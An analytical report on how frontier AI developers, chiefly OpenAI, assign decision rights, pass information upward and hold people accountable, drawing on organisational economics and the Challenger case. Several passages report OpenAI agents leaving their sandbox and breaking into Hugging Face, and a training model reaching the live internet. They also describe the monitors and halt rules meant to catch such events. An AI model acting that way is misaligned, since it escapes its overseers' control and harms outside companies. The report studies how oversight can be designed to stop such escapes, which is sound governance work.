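# Decision rights, information and accountability inside AI developers

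## Who decides what in a company that builds frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make consequential decisions throughout each model's life, starting with whether to train it. Researchers, engineers, security staff, lawyers, executives and directors each have a part in making these decisions. How a company divides these roles largely determines who can start or stop something dangerous.

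### The units and the decisions they face

Names and boundaries differ between companies, but the main units are easy to recognise. Research and training staff design the models and run the training. Evaluation staff measure what a model can do, including harmful things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Security staff guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and maintain the sandboxes (isolated computer environments where models are trained and tested). Alignment researchers try to get models to act as their developers intend. Safety engineers, often in the same department, build filters and monitors around the model in case it misbehaves anyway. Product teams turn the model into something customers can use, and lawyers and compliance officers work out what the law requires. Executives allocate money, staff and computing power.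 The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets new AI laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists who may propose changes to it: the heads of safety systems and of preparedness (the unit for catastrophic risks), the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the executive leadership and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from several departments. The list does not include the heads of research or product, unless they count as executive leadership.

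Six decisions recur with every model. The first is whether to start a training run, which commits a great deal of computing power. Security concerns can also delay a run. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads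 until the training runs met the new requirements.

To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators have to weaken or remove its refusals, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on dangerous tasks even if it has the skill to do them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, provides for tests on a version of the model that approximates the most a determined misuser could get out of it. Someone has to decide whether the sandbox is good enough for such a test. The evaluators want the result, but security staff usually know the sandbox best.

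The decision to use a model inside the company is easy to overlook because internal use has no launch date and no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively for the organisation that developed it, and reports that governance of it appeared to be absent. This has changed to some extent at OpenAI, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Moving a model into internal deployment is a large step because employees can then give it access to more of the internet, to Slack, to code and to internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). However, the governance framework of May 2026 applies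 mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases.

Releasing a model to the public is the decision outsiders see, and the one for which OpenAI has set out the roles most fully.

Stops vary widely in how much work they disrupt. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reported that these teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to IT之家, a system that OpenAI calls the Control Room can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. In September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Someone on a night shift can reasonably hold the right to cut off model output, but an 11-day halt upsets schedules and budgets across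 the company, so one would expect an executive to order it.

The last of the six is telling outsiders. After an incident, OpenAI's staff investigate the cause, scope and impact, and the company then analyses whether any law or voluntary commitment obliges it to report. Whoever makes that judgement relies on what the investigators found and passed on. The judgement also depends on which definition of harm they use. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

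### What it means to hold a decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on and take an action, and add that power means the decision will take effect. Because the decision must take effect, a safety researcher who may only recommend stopping a training run has no decision right over it, however senior she is, but an on-call engineer who may stop it does.

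In principle, they write, the board and the chief executive's office hold all of a modern corporation's decision rights and assign them by rules, which the chief executive's office enforces through rewards and punishments. An employee who is given a right cannot sell it to someone else. A machine operator may have the right to run and maintain a machine, but not to sell it and keep the money. In a market, rights tend to move to whoever values them most, often the person who knows best how to use them. Companies have no automatic process for this, so someone near the top has to assign each right deliberately and can also take it back. Holding a right under the rules (formal authority) does not guarantee control over what happens (real authority), which often comes from knowing more.

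A decision also has stages, and different people can hold the right to each. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four:

- initiation, generating proposals for the use of resources;
- ratification, choosing which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, executing the chosen ones;
- monitoring, measuring how well the people who decide have performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

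Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. Their main claim is that organisations that survive separate management from control when the managers of a decision do not bear a major share of its financial consequences. Separation here means that nobody has exclusive management and control rights over the same decision, though a person can manage some decisions and control others. In bookkeeping, for example, the clerk who sends out the bills should not also record the customers' payments.

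Separating the management of decisions from their control takes time and effort, and Fama and Jensen do not recommend it for every firm. In a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them do both, and to limit the harm by having them own the firm.

This argument has two limits when applied to AI. First, it rests on a survey of organisational forms. Large corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all separate the two functions, so the separation presumably helps them survive. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't compare firms that separate the functions well with firms that do so badly. Second, Fama and Jensen were concerned with protecting residual claimants, who are entitled to whatever is left once the firm has paid everyone else. In a large corporation, these are the shareholders. Someone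 whose hospital goes offline in an AI-assisted cyberattack is not a residual claimant, and a controller will look after that person only if the controller's duties extend that far. They may at OpenAI, because when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained.

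### One release, step by step

When OpenAI releases a model, for example, different people handle the four steps. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the roles described below. Business Today reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. Other developers may assign the roles differently.

The research and product teams that built the model and want to ship it would normally propose its release. The proposal needs evidence, so staff evaluate the model and report what it can do. If it crosses the threshold for "High" capability, meaning it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, it needs safeguards before release. A second report covers how well those safeguards work.

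The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. It cannot block a decision, and OpenAI's rules state that the leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms.

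The chief executive or a designee is responsible for ratification, which means making the go/no-go decision and accepting any residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place). The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

Implementation goes back down to product, engineering and security staff, who switch on the filters, set limits on use and perhaps admit customers in stages.

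"Monitoring" has two meanings here. In an AI company it usually means watching the model, with classifiers and human reviewers looking for misuse or strange behaviour. Fama and Jensen use it to mean watching the people who made the decision. A company can be very good at monitoring its model and still never check whether the executive who approved a release judged the evidence well. At OpenAI, the board and its committee would be responsible for that check.

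Below the chief executive, proposing a release is separate from approving it, at least on paper, since no research team can release its own model. The separation is weaker at the top, where the chief executive runs the organisation that proposes and carries out the release, appoints the advisers and also ratifies the decision. Fama and Jensen expected a board to keep the rights to ratify and monitor major policy initiatives, but OpenAI's board has a right to reverse decisions, so a release goes ahead unless the directors step in. In its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company is even less definite about the advisers' role, stating that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

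Where the safety staff sit also affects this. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Glaese, whose title covers research as well as safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineering earlier influence over model development, product design and launches, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report from Yeniçağ. He has a point, since safeguards are easier to design in than to add later. But that influence draws safety staff into decision management, and if they later judge the finished model, they are checking their own work. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and passed its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database. Whether control suffered depends on how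 independent those groups are, which cannot be judged from a notice of the reorganisation alone.

### Doing the task and answering for the outcome

From here on, responsibility means the duty to carry out a task, and accountability means the duty to explain the outcome to someone entitled to ask and to bear consequences if the explanation is poor. Different people often hold these duties. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI looks at an alert for twenty minutes and wrongly dismisses it as false. She was responsible for checking it, but whoever set up the arrangement must answer for whether one engineer could have handled that many alerts and whether 30 minutes was a sensible limit. Managers can delegate the checking but remain accountable for having delegated it sensibly.

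Company documents tend to be clearer about responsibility. The governance framework has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, and it assigns compliance with the California law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. A regulator can therefore see which company to pursue, but this assignment does not identify a manager who is accountable inside the company. The *Preparedness Framework* comes closer for releases, because the chief executive or one designated person decides whether to accept the residual risk.

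### Why the division matters more here

Frontier AI developers need to be clearer about who decides what than most software companies, because their models can harm outsiders before release and leave little time to respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside OpenAI's research systems. Few people can judge what a new model is capable of, and even they work with incomplete evidence. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is enough time to reach an executive, though a replay of a known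 incident is an easy test. In September, however, a model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, with the run still under way. A board committee cannot convene that quickly, so the person on shift must already have the authority to stop the run.

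## Whether authority should sit with those who know most

The people closest to a model usually know most about it. That is a reason to let the person on shift stop a training run, and it may also be a reason to delegate most other decisions in an AI company. But those people may want different things from the people above them, and economists have worked out in some detail when their knowledge should outweigh that difference.

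### Knowledge that is costly to transfer

The argument for giving decisions to people lower in an organization goes back to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which opposed central planning. Hayek argued that economic decisions depend largely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle part of the day, a half-empty freighter or one worker's unusual skill. A planning board cannot use such facts, because they lose their value when they are combined into statistics. A planner who knows the total empty space on all the ships at sea still does not know which ship to load. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide.

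Jensen and Meckling accepted this but thought Hayek had presumed, without explaining how, that markets would pass decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge and that those people would decide well. He also took it as given who knows what, whereas Jensen and Meckling asked how hard it is to pass knowledge on. General knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, is easy to transfer. Specific knowledge is hard to transfer because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it. The quirks of one machine are specific knowledge, and so is most science, since buying a physics textbook does not teach the buyer physics.

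An AI evaluation produces some knowledge that is easy to pass on, such as a benchmark score, which anyone can read. What an evaluator learns from reading several hundred transcripts is much harder to pass on, such as whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool kept crashing.

Jensen and Meckling point out that to send only the fact that will matter, a sender has to know beforehand which one it is. Otherwise she must send a whole body of knowledge, most of which the recipient will never use. The effort of sending all of it is therefore the relevant measure, even though after an accident it often looks as though one short message would have prevented it.

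A company can bring knowledge and authority together by moving either one. Moving authority down has a cost, because subordinates have their own aims. The company has to pay for supervision and incentives, and still accept some decisions that its leaders would not have made. Jensen and Meckling plot the cost of poor information and the cost of differing aims against a decision's distance from the chief executive's office. At the very top, the cost of poor information is high and the cost of differing aims is zero. Further down, the information cost falls until the decision reaches whoever has the relevant knowledge, while the cost of differing aims rises faster and faster. The best place for the decision is where the sum of the two costs is lowest. Even there, the company makes some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of differing aims.

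Giving authority to those who know most does not always favour the lowest ranks. A finance chief may have the specific knowledge needed for borrowing decisions, and a general counsel may have it for dealing with a regulator. Jensen and Meckling expected regulation to centralise decisions for that reason. They thought information technology could either centralise or decentralise them. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to direct its shops hour by hour from headquarters, while J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose their own stock.

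The two cost curves are an aid to thinking, and Jensen and Meckling did not measure them in any company. They also mention that people's incentives to gather information depend on who has authority, but they do not model this.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a model around this point. A superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which look identical at first. A project can be any course of action, including a response to an emergency.

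The superior's best project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's best project is worth b to him, perhaps because it is interesting, helps his career or takes less work. On average, she receives αB if his preferred project is chosen, and he receives βb if hers is. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two people's aims agree. When α = 1, his choice is as good for her as her own.

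The superior and the subordinate each spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the subordinate, with probability e. Some projects are bad enough that a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick one at random, so if neither learns the payoffs, no project is chosen and both receive zero.

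Suppose the superior keeps formal authority. If she knows the payoffs, she picks her own project. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. He then has real authority without any formal authority. If she delegates instead, he picks his own project whenever he knows the payoffs, and follows her suggestion when only she does. Leaving out the cost of effort, her expected payoffs are:

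- if she keeps authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- if she delegates: eαB + (1 − e)EB

For example, let B = 100 and E = 0.3. Let e be 0.8 if she keeps authority and 0.95 if she delegates, since he has more reason to study the projects when she cannot overrule him.

| | She keeps authority | She delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice prevails | 30% | 1.5% |
| His choice prevails | 56% | 95% |
| Nothing happens | 14% | 3.5% |
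| Her payoff at α = 0.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| Her payoff at α = 0.7 | 69.2 | 68.0 |

At α = 0.9 she receives 80.4 (30 + 50.4) by keeping authority and 87 (85.5 + 1.5) by delegating, so she should delegate. At α = 0.7 she does slightly better by keeping authority. The two options are equal at an α of about 0.73. While she keeps authority, his choice prevails almost twice as often as hers, although an outsider reading the company's rules would conclude that she makes every decision.

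Delegating to a subordinate who already knows more helps his superior here only if it leads him to find out more still. When only he knows the payoffs, he gets his way whether or not she delegates. Formal authority changes the outcome only when both know, which happens in 24% of cases if e stays at 0.8, and she is then better off deciding herself. For her to break even from delegating, his chance of knowing has to rise from 0.8 to just 0.84 at α = 0.9, but to 0.98 at α = 0.7. Anyone who proposes giving a decision to the experts should therefore ask whether they would learn more as a result.

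Aghion and Tirole show why he would normally learn more if she delegates. If β is below 1, delegation raises the return on his extra effort from (1 − E)b to (1 − βE)b. Her own return on studying the projects falls from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B, or from 28 to 5 in the example with α = 0.9, so she would study them much less and E would drop below 0.3. This hardly affects her payoff, because even with E at zero she would receive 85.5 from delegating and save the effort. But she would know very little about the projects if she ever needed to take the decision back.

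An exception arises when the subordinate already knows of an easy option that suits him and harms his superior. With full authority, he could choose it and find out nothing more. An evaluator who could sign off a model without testing it would be in this position. Aghion and Tirole propose that the superior forbid the option in advance if both know about it, or keep a veto for that case.

### What gives subordinates real authority

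The superior in the example knows the payoffs 30% of the time. Anything that lowers this figure gives her subordinates more real authority, even if no one changes the rules.

The obvious cause of overload is having too many subordinates. Aghion and Tirole conclude, oddly, that a firm should always overload its managers to some degree, because an overloaded manager cannot interfere, and subordinates who know this work harder to find good projects. Their result concerns profit, however. A head of safety with too many evaluations to follow also cannot interfere, and it is hard to see who benefits from that.

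Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less time the superior should spend checking the proposal, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she will approve it without checking. Aghion and Tirole point out, without analyzing it in detail, that a subordinate might therefore delay proposing a project she would dislike. A product team that brings its release proposal to the chief executive on the afternoon before the launch would face less checking, even if it hadn't delayed on purpose.

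Paying the subordinate a bonus tied to profit encourages him to find a profitable project and gives the superior less reason to check his work. Having several superiors can weaken or strengthen oversight. Each may leave the checking to the others, or the subordinate may play them off against one another, but superiors who disagree may also check more closely and veto more often.

These are deductions from assumptions, and Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions benefit, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. A low count doesn't prove that subordinates have real authority, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, advises on releases but cannot block them. If the leadership never overruled the group's recommendations,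 the group might have a great deal of real authority, or its members might recommend only what they expected the leadership to accept.

### Delegating or asking for advice

Instead of delegating, a superior could ask the expert what he knows and then decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two options and finds that she should delegate unless their aims differ too much relative to her own uncertainty.

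Suppose the right length for an evaluation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours. The evaluator knows the right length, but he always wants 10 hours more than the executive does. The executive's loss grows with the square of the error. If she lets the evaluator decide, every evaluation runs 10 hours too long.

If she asks for advice, he has a reason to exaggerate, so she has a reason to discount what he tells her. The most he can credibly convey is whether the right length is below or above 30 hours. She then picks the middle of the range he indicates, either 15 or 65 hours. If the right length is exactly 30 hours, he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by misreporting which side of 30 the answer is on. Her typical error (root mean square) is about 18 hours, compared with about 29 if she ignored him and chose 50 every time.

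In this case, delegation remains the better choice until his bias reaches about 29 hours, which is also the standard deviation of her uncertainty. If she already knew that the answer lay between 40 and 60 hours, the limit would fall to about 6 hours, and a bias of 10 hours would be reason enough to keep the decision. The choice therefore depends on the size of his bias relative to her uncertainty, so the less the executive knows, the larger the conflict of aims she can tolerate.

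Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. The downside of a veto is that a subordinate who might face one adjusts what he proposes. Leaders of AI companies tend to overlook this and treat a veto as a safeguard with no downside.

Later research has narrowed the result. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that advice can beat delegation if the superior can limit how precisely the expert learns the facts. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a senior official between the superior and the expert. For some degrees of conflict, a senior official who leans the opposite way from the expert can improve the advice that reaches the superior, and delegation then does worse. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to investigate. He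 learns what serves himself if he has full authority, but may sometimes look for facts equally useful to both sides if he has to persuade someone.

Dessein's condition is probably best treated as a rule of thumb for a superior dealing with one expert who already knows the answer. AI evaluators rarely fit that description, since much of their job is deciding what to test.

### Who should be able to halt an evaluation

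In a hypothetical case, evaluators are testing a model overnight with its refusals weakened, and a monitor reports that the model has opened an unplanned network connection. The company could let the run continue, cut the connection, suspend the run, or shut it down and wipe the machines. The right to choose could belong to the evaluator in charge of the test, the security engineer on shift, or a vice president asleep at home.

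The security engineer can read the logs and knows the weak points of the sandbox. The evaluator knows whether the task called for a connection. The vice president knows how much a lost night would cost and what the company has promised to finish by Friday. She can easily pass on what she knows beforehand by telling the shift that losing a night is acceptable. The engineer cannot convey his reading of the logs in a phone call in the middle of the night. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, the right to halt therefore belongs with someone on shift.

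Whether the evaluator or the engineer should have the right to halt depends partly on their aims. The evaluator wants his results, so he has the most to lose by halting. The engineer may halt too readily, because he expects blame for a breach and very little for a lost night.

If the vice president keeps formal authority, the engineer wakes her, she asks what he recommends, and she agrees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has real authority anyway, and the call only adds a delay, which their basic model leaves out. Dessein's contrast between advice and delegation also matters less here. An executive can choose a number of hours between the expert's suggestion and her own preference, but she can't partly halt a run. If she will follow the engineer's recommendation regardless, delegating and asking for advice differ only in the delay.

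The vice president could still undo the engineer's decision the next morning. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation below it is informal. The engineer's right to halt therefore depends on the vice president's restraint. If she reprimands him after two false alarms, he will hesitate over the third, even if his job description gives him the right to halt. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can solve this by building a reputation for stepping in only when a great deal is at stake.

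They also describe contingent delegation, which suits this case well. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse him afterwards with some difficulty. She will do so only when the stakes justify the difficulty, which preserves much of his initiative and some of her control. How hard reversal is depends on what he did. Restarting a suspended evaluation may take hours, but nobody can undo a break-in at another company. It therefore makes sense to let the engineer halt the evaluation alone and to let the vice president order a restart, perhaps with a second approval. Letting the evaluator carry on over the engineer's objection would be a mistake, because a reversal might come too late.

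There is more reason to move the decision up when a halt lasts for days. By then the vice president has had time to learn what happened, so E is higher, and the costs have spread to teams the engineer knows nothing about. The need to coordinate those teams is a weaker reason than it looks. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that a greater need for coordination makes division managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters. In their model, leaving decisions with the divisions can be better even when coordination is extremely important.

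### When doing nothing means carrying on

Aghion and Tirole assign a payoff of zero to the case in which neither person knows anything. This is reasonable for a new product, since not building it harms no one. But an evaluation that is already running continues until someone stops it, so if nobody understands an alert about it, the danger continues too.

Suppose that in the worked example an unresolved alert lowers the superior's payoff by an average of L. This happens in 14% of cases if she keeps authority and in 3.5% if she delegates. At α = 0.7, her payoff becomes 69.2 − 0.14L if she keeps authority and 68.0 − 0.035L if she delegates. Delegation is now better once L exceeds about 11, a ninth of the value of the best response. At L = 50, delegating gives her 66.3 and keeping authority gives her 62.2. When inaction is dangerous, a company should accept a larger difference in aims to have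 someone on the spot who is likely to understand the problem.

Alternatively, the company can set a safe default for when nobody knows, which partly makes up for having the wrong person in charge. If halting would do a hundredth of the harm of a breach, someone who knows nothing more should halt whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, staff who are still in doubt are similarly expected to pause. Such a rule replaces the harm of an unattended breach with the loss of a night. If it cut L from 50 to 5 in the example, the superior would again do slightly better by keeping authority, by 68.5 to 67.8.

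In the basic model, a superior who knows nothing also approves every proposal, because the subordinate's favourite project always gives her some benefit. But a proposal to continue a run might be disastrous. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a version of this problem in which one project would harm the superior and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. In the halting case, she would demand proof that the alert was false before letting the run continue, but would let someone stop it without proof.

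Aghion and Tirole's assumption about knowledge is harder to repair. In their model, people either know all the payoffs or know that they know nothing, but a tired engineer can be confident and wrong. He may also rely on an AI monitor to separate real alerts from false ones when he has no time to check the results. By their definition, the monitor would then have much of the real authority over the run, even though no one gave it any.

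### Harm to people outside the company

B is what the superior's best choice is worth to her. It includes harm to outsiders only so far as she cares about it or expects to pay for it. The same applies to α, which measures how well the subordinate's choices serve her. A security engineer has a low α if he is either more cautious or more reckless than his vice president, and in the model both are equally good reasons to deny him authority.

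As an example with invented numbers, suppose α is still 0.7, where the superior narrowly prefers to decide for herself, and ignore for now the cases in which nothing happens. Suppose also that her preferred responses do an average of 20 units of harm to outsiders, because she is anxious to finish the evaluation, and that the engineer's do 5. Counting that harm, the total is 60.4 if she keeps authority and about 63 if she delegates, so the engineer should decide. If her responses do 5 units of harm and the engineer's do 20, the totals are 56.5 and 48.9, and she should certainly keep the decision. She narrowly prefers to keep it in both cases, because the harm to outsiders doesn't affect her own payoff.

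A company that wants to protect outsiders therefore has to ask whose choices are better for outsiders, as well as whose choices its executives like. Tying the engineer's bonus to profit does not help, because it raises α by making him overlook the same things his superior does.

Bester's *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* comes closer to the problem. It treats authority as the right to take decisions that affect other members of an organisation, and concludes that this right should go to whoever has the most at stake. But it also considers only members. A hospital whose systems an escaped agent might break into has more at stake than anyone on the shift, but the analysis leaves it out because it isn't part of the company.

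The law can make B, the superior's benefit, reflect some of the harm it leaves out by making her pay for that harm. Aghion and Tirole describe the traditional view that a superior should be liable for harm to third parties if she had the power to intervene and the subordinate cannot afford the damages. They also report growing support among legal specialists for considering real authority, which would make directors with few activities to supervise more liable than directors with many. That seems fairer to individual directors, but it would reward companies for overloading their executives.

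Aghion and Tirole warn that heavier liability may also push firms to split off activities they ought to keep, as seems to have happened in the United States after new environmental liability rules. An AI developer might hand its most dangerous evaluations to a contractor, which would leave its own security engineers unable to read the logs or halt the run.

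## How executives and boards come not to know

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior is ignorant because studying the options takes effort. In a company, what she knows also depends on what other people choose to report, and on rules that can keep a fact from her even when nobody means to hide it. Research on organisations describes five ways a superior can end up uninformed, and they call for different remedies. Asking for more reports helps if nobody thought to send one, but does little if the person writing the report wants to look good.

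### Experts who guard what they know

The sociologist Max Weber wrote the classic account of bureaucracy. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model as a hierarchy of professional, disciplined officials who follow impersonal rules and hold their posts on merit. Weber argued in *Economy and Society* that such officials gain power over the people they serve. A minister, for example, is an amateur among experts who know the subject and the files, and who can add to this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it well beyond that need because it made them harder to control.

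He made an exception for the capitalist entrepreneur, who could know his own business better than his staff did. A founder who still trains models might qualify, but an outside director of an AI company does not. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial in which the co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. She said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She meant that there is no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. A director therefore has to trust the people who chose and ran the tests.

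*The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), by the French sociologist Michel Crozier, describes a similar kind of power much lower in the hierarchy. In the state tobacco factories he studied, rules settled almost everything except when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so production workers depended on them and supervisors could not challenge them. The maintenance workers taught one another by word of mouth, and the blueprints and repair instructions had disappeared from the factories. Crozier concluded that power goes to whoever controls an uncertainty that matters to others. This gives experts a reason not to write things down. A team that alone knows why a training run keeps failing, or which security alerts are safe to ignore, is in much the same position.

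OpenAI's board faced its employees' power when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The board had the formal right to dismiss him, but hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding his return, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts. Nobody else could have run the company's models in their place, and Altman was back within five days.

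### Loss and softening between ranks

An executive can't read everything her staff write, so people below her have to summarise. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock compared the result to a game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose that an evaluator, a team lead, a head of safety and a chief executive each pass on 80% of what matters. The board then receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If each of them passed on 90%, it would receive 66%. If each still passed on 80% but two of the four ranks were removed, it would receive 64%.

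Oliver Williamson used this kind of multiplication in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. Each extra layer of management lets executives direct more staff, but a smaller share of the staff's work follows what executives intend. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl and ending with a recognisable cat.

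Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials exaggerate information that reflects well on them and play down the rest. Suppose that half of an AI company's safety findings are reassuring and half are worrying, and that each of four levels of management passes on 95% of the reassuring findings it receives but only 80% of the worrying ones. Out of 100 findings, the board would hear about 41 reassuring ones and 20 worrying ones. It would conclude that a third of the findings were worrying, and it couldn't tell from the reports that the true share was half.

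Downs also described three defences against distorted or incomplete reports. A superior can discount what she hears, which works if she knows which way the sender leans but penalises honest senders. She can bypass a rank and talk to the staff below. She can also set up two channels. If each carries 41% of what matters and they lose facts independently, together they carry 65%. The gain disappears if both channels rely on the same evaluator's summary.

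OpenAI's release process has several such steps between the evaluators and the board. "The model failed, but the tool kept crashing" can easily become "the model is below the threshold" on the way up. Superiors can soften information too. Robertson and colleagues report that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear.

The 80% is an illustration, since no one has measured the figure inside an AI developer. Assuming a constant rate is also too simple, because a dramatic finding may reach the board intact while a doubt about the test method is lost in the first summary.

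### Structural secrecy

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next day. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the dispute. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

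NASA managers did not tell their superiors about the Thiokol engineers' objections to the launch, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that this was not a cover-up. The managers believed they had settled the matter at their own level, and the reporting rules did not require them to pass on settled matters. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions, procedures and paperwork can prevent people from knowing or understanding something even when everyone follows the rules. At NASA, each review also shortened the documents for the next, and specialists in one field could not interpret the files of another. Some of the Thiokol engineers instead blamed managers, who they said had put the schedule first.

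AI developers have a similar weak point when they share a model with a partner. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviews risky releases, had evaluated the model (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Microsoft denied an earlier version of this claim, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024.

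Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that an outside director learned of the Indian test from an employee in passing, after a board meeting of several hours in which Altman had not mentioned it. This was structural secrecy if he considered a partner's small trial too minor for the board, or softening if he left it out to avoid questions. A rule requiring him to report every skipped review would have helped in the first case and at least made the omission a clear breach in the second.

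### Deliberate compartments

A company can also restrict information on purpose, giving people only what they need for their own work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI did this while developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry. Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared parts of the office.

Unlike structural secrecy, compartments are deliberate, and whoever chose them can open them. But they defeat one of Downs's defences, because an executive who bypasses a manager to question the staff below will learn little if each of them knows only one piece. A safety researcher outside the compartment can't object to a project she has never heard of, and the people inside may not know that she has already studied the same problem.

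### Preferring not to know

In the cases so far, the superior wanted the information. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people always want it. Students chose between taking $6 and giving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the even split. Another group knew only their own payoffs. For them, the $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and they could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click, and most of them took the $6.

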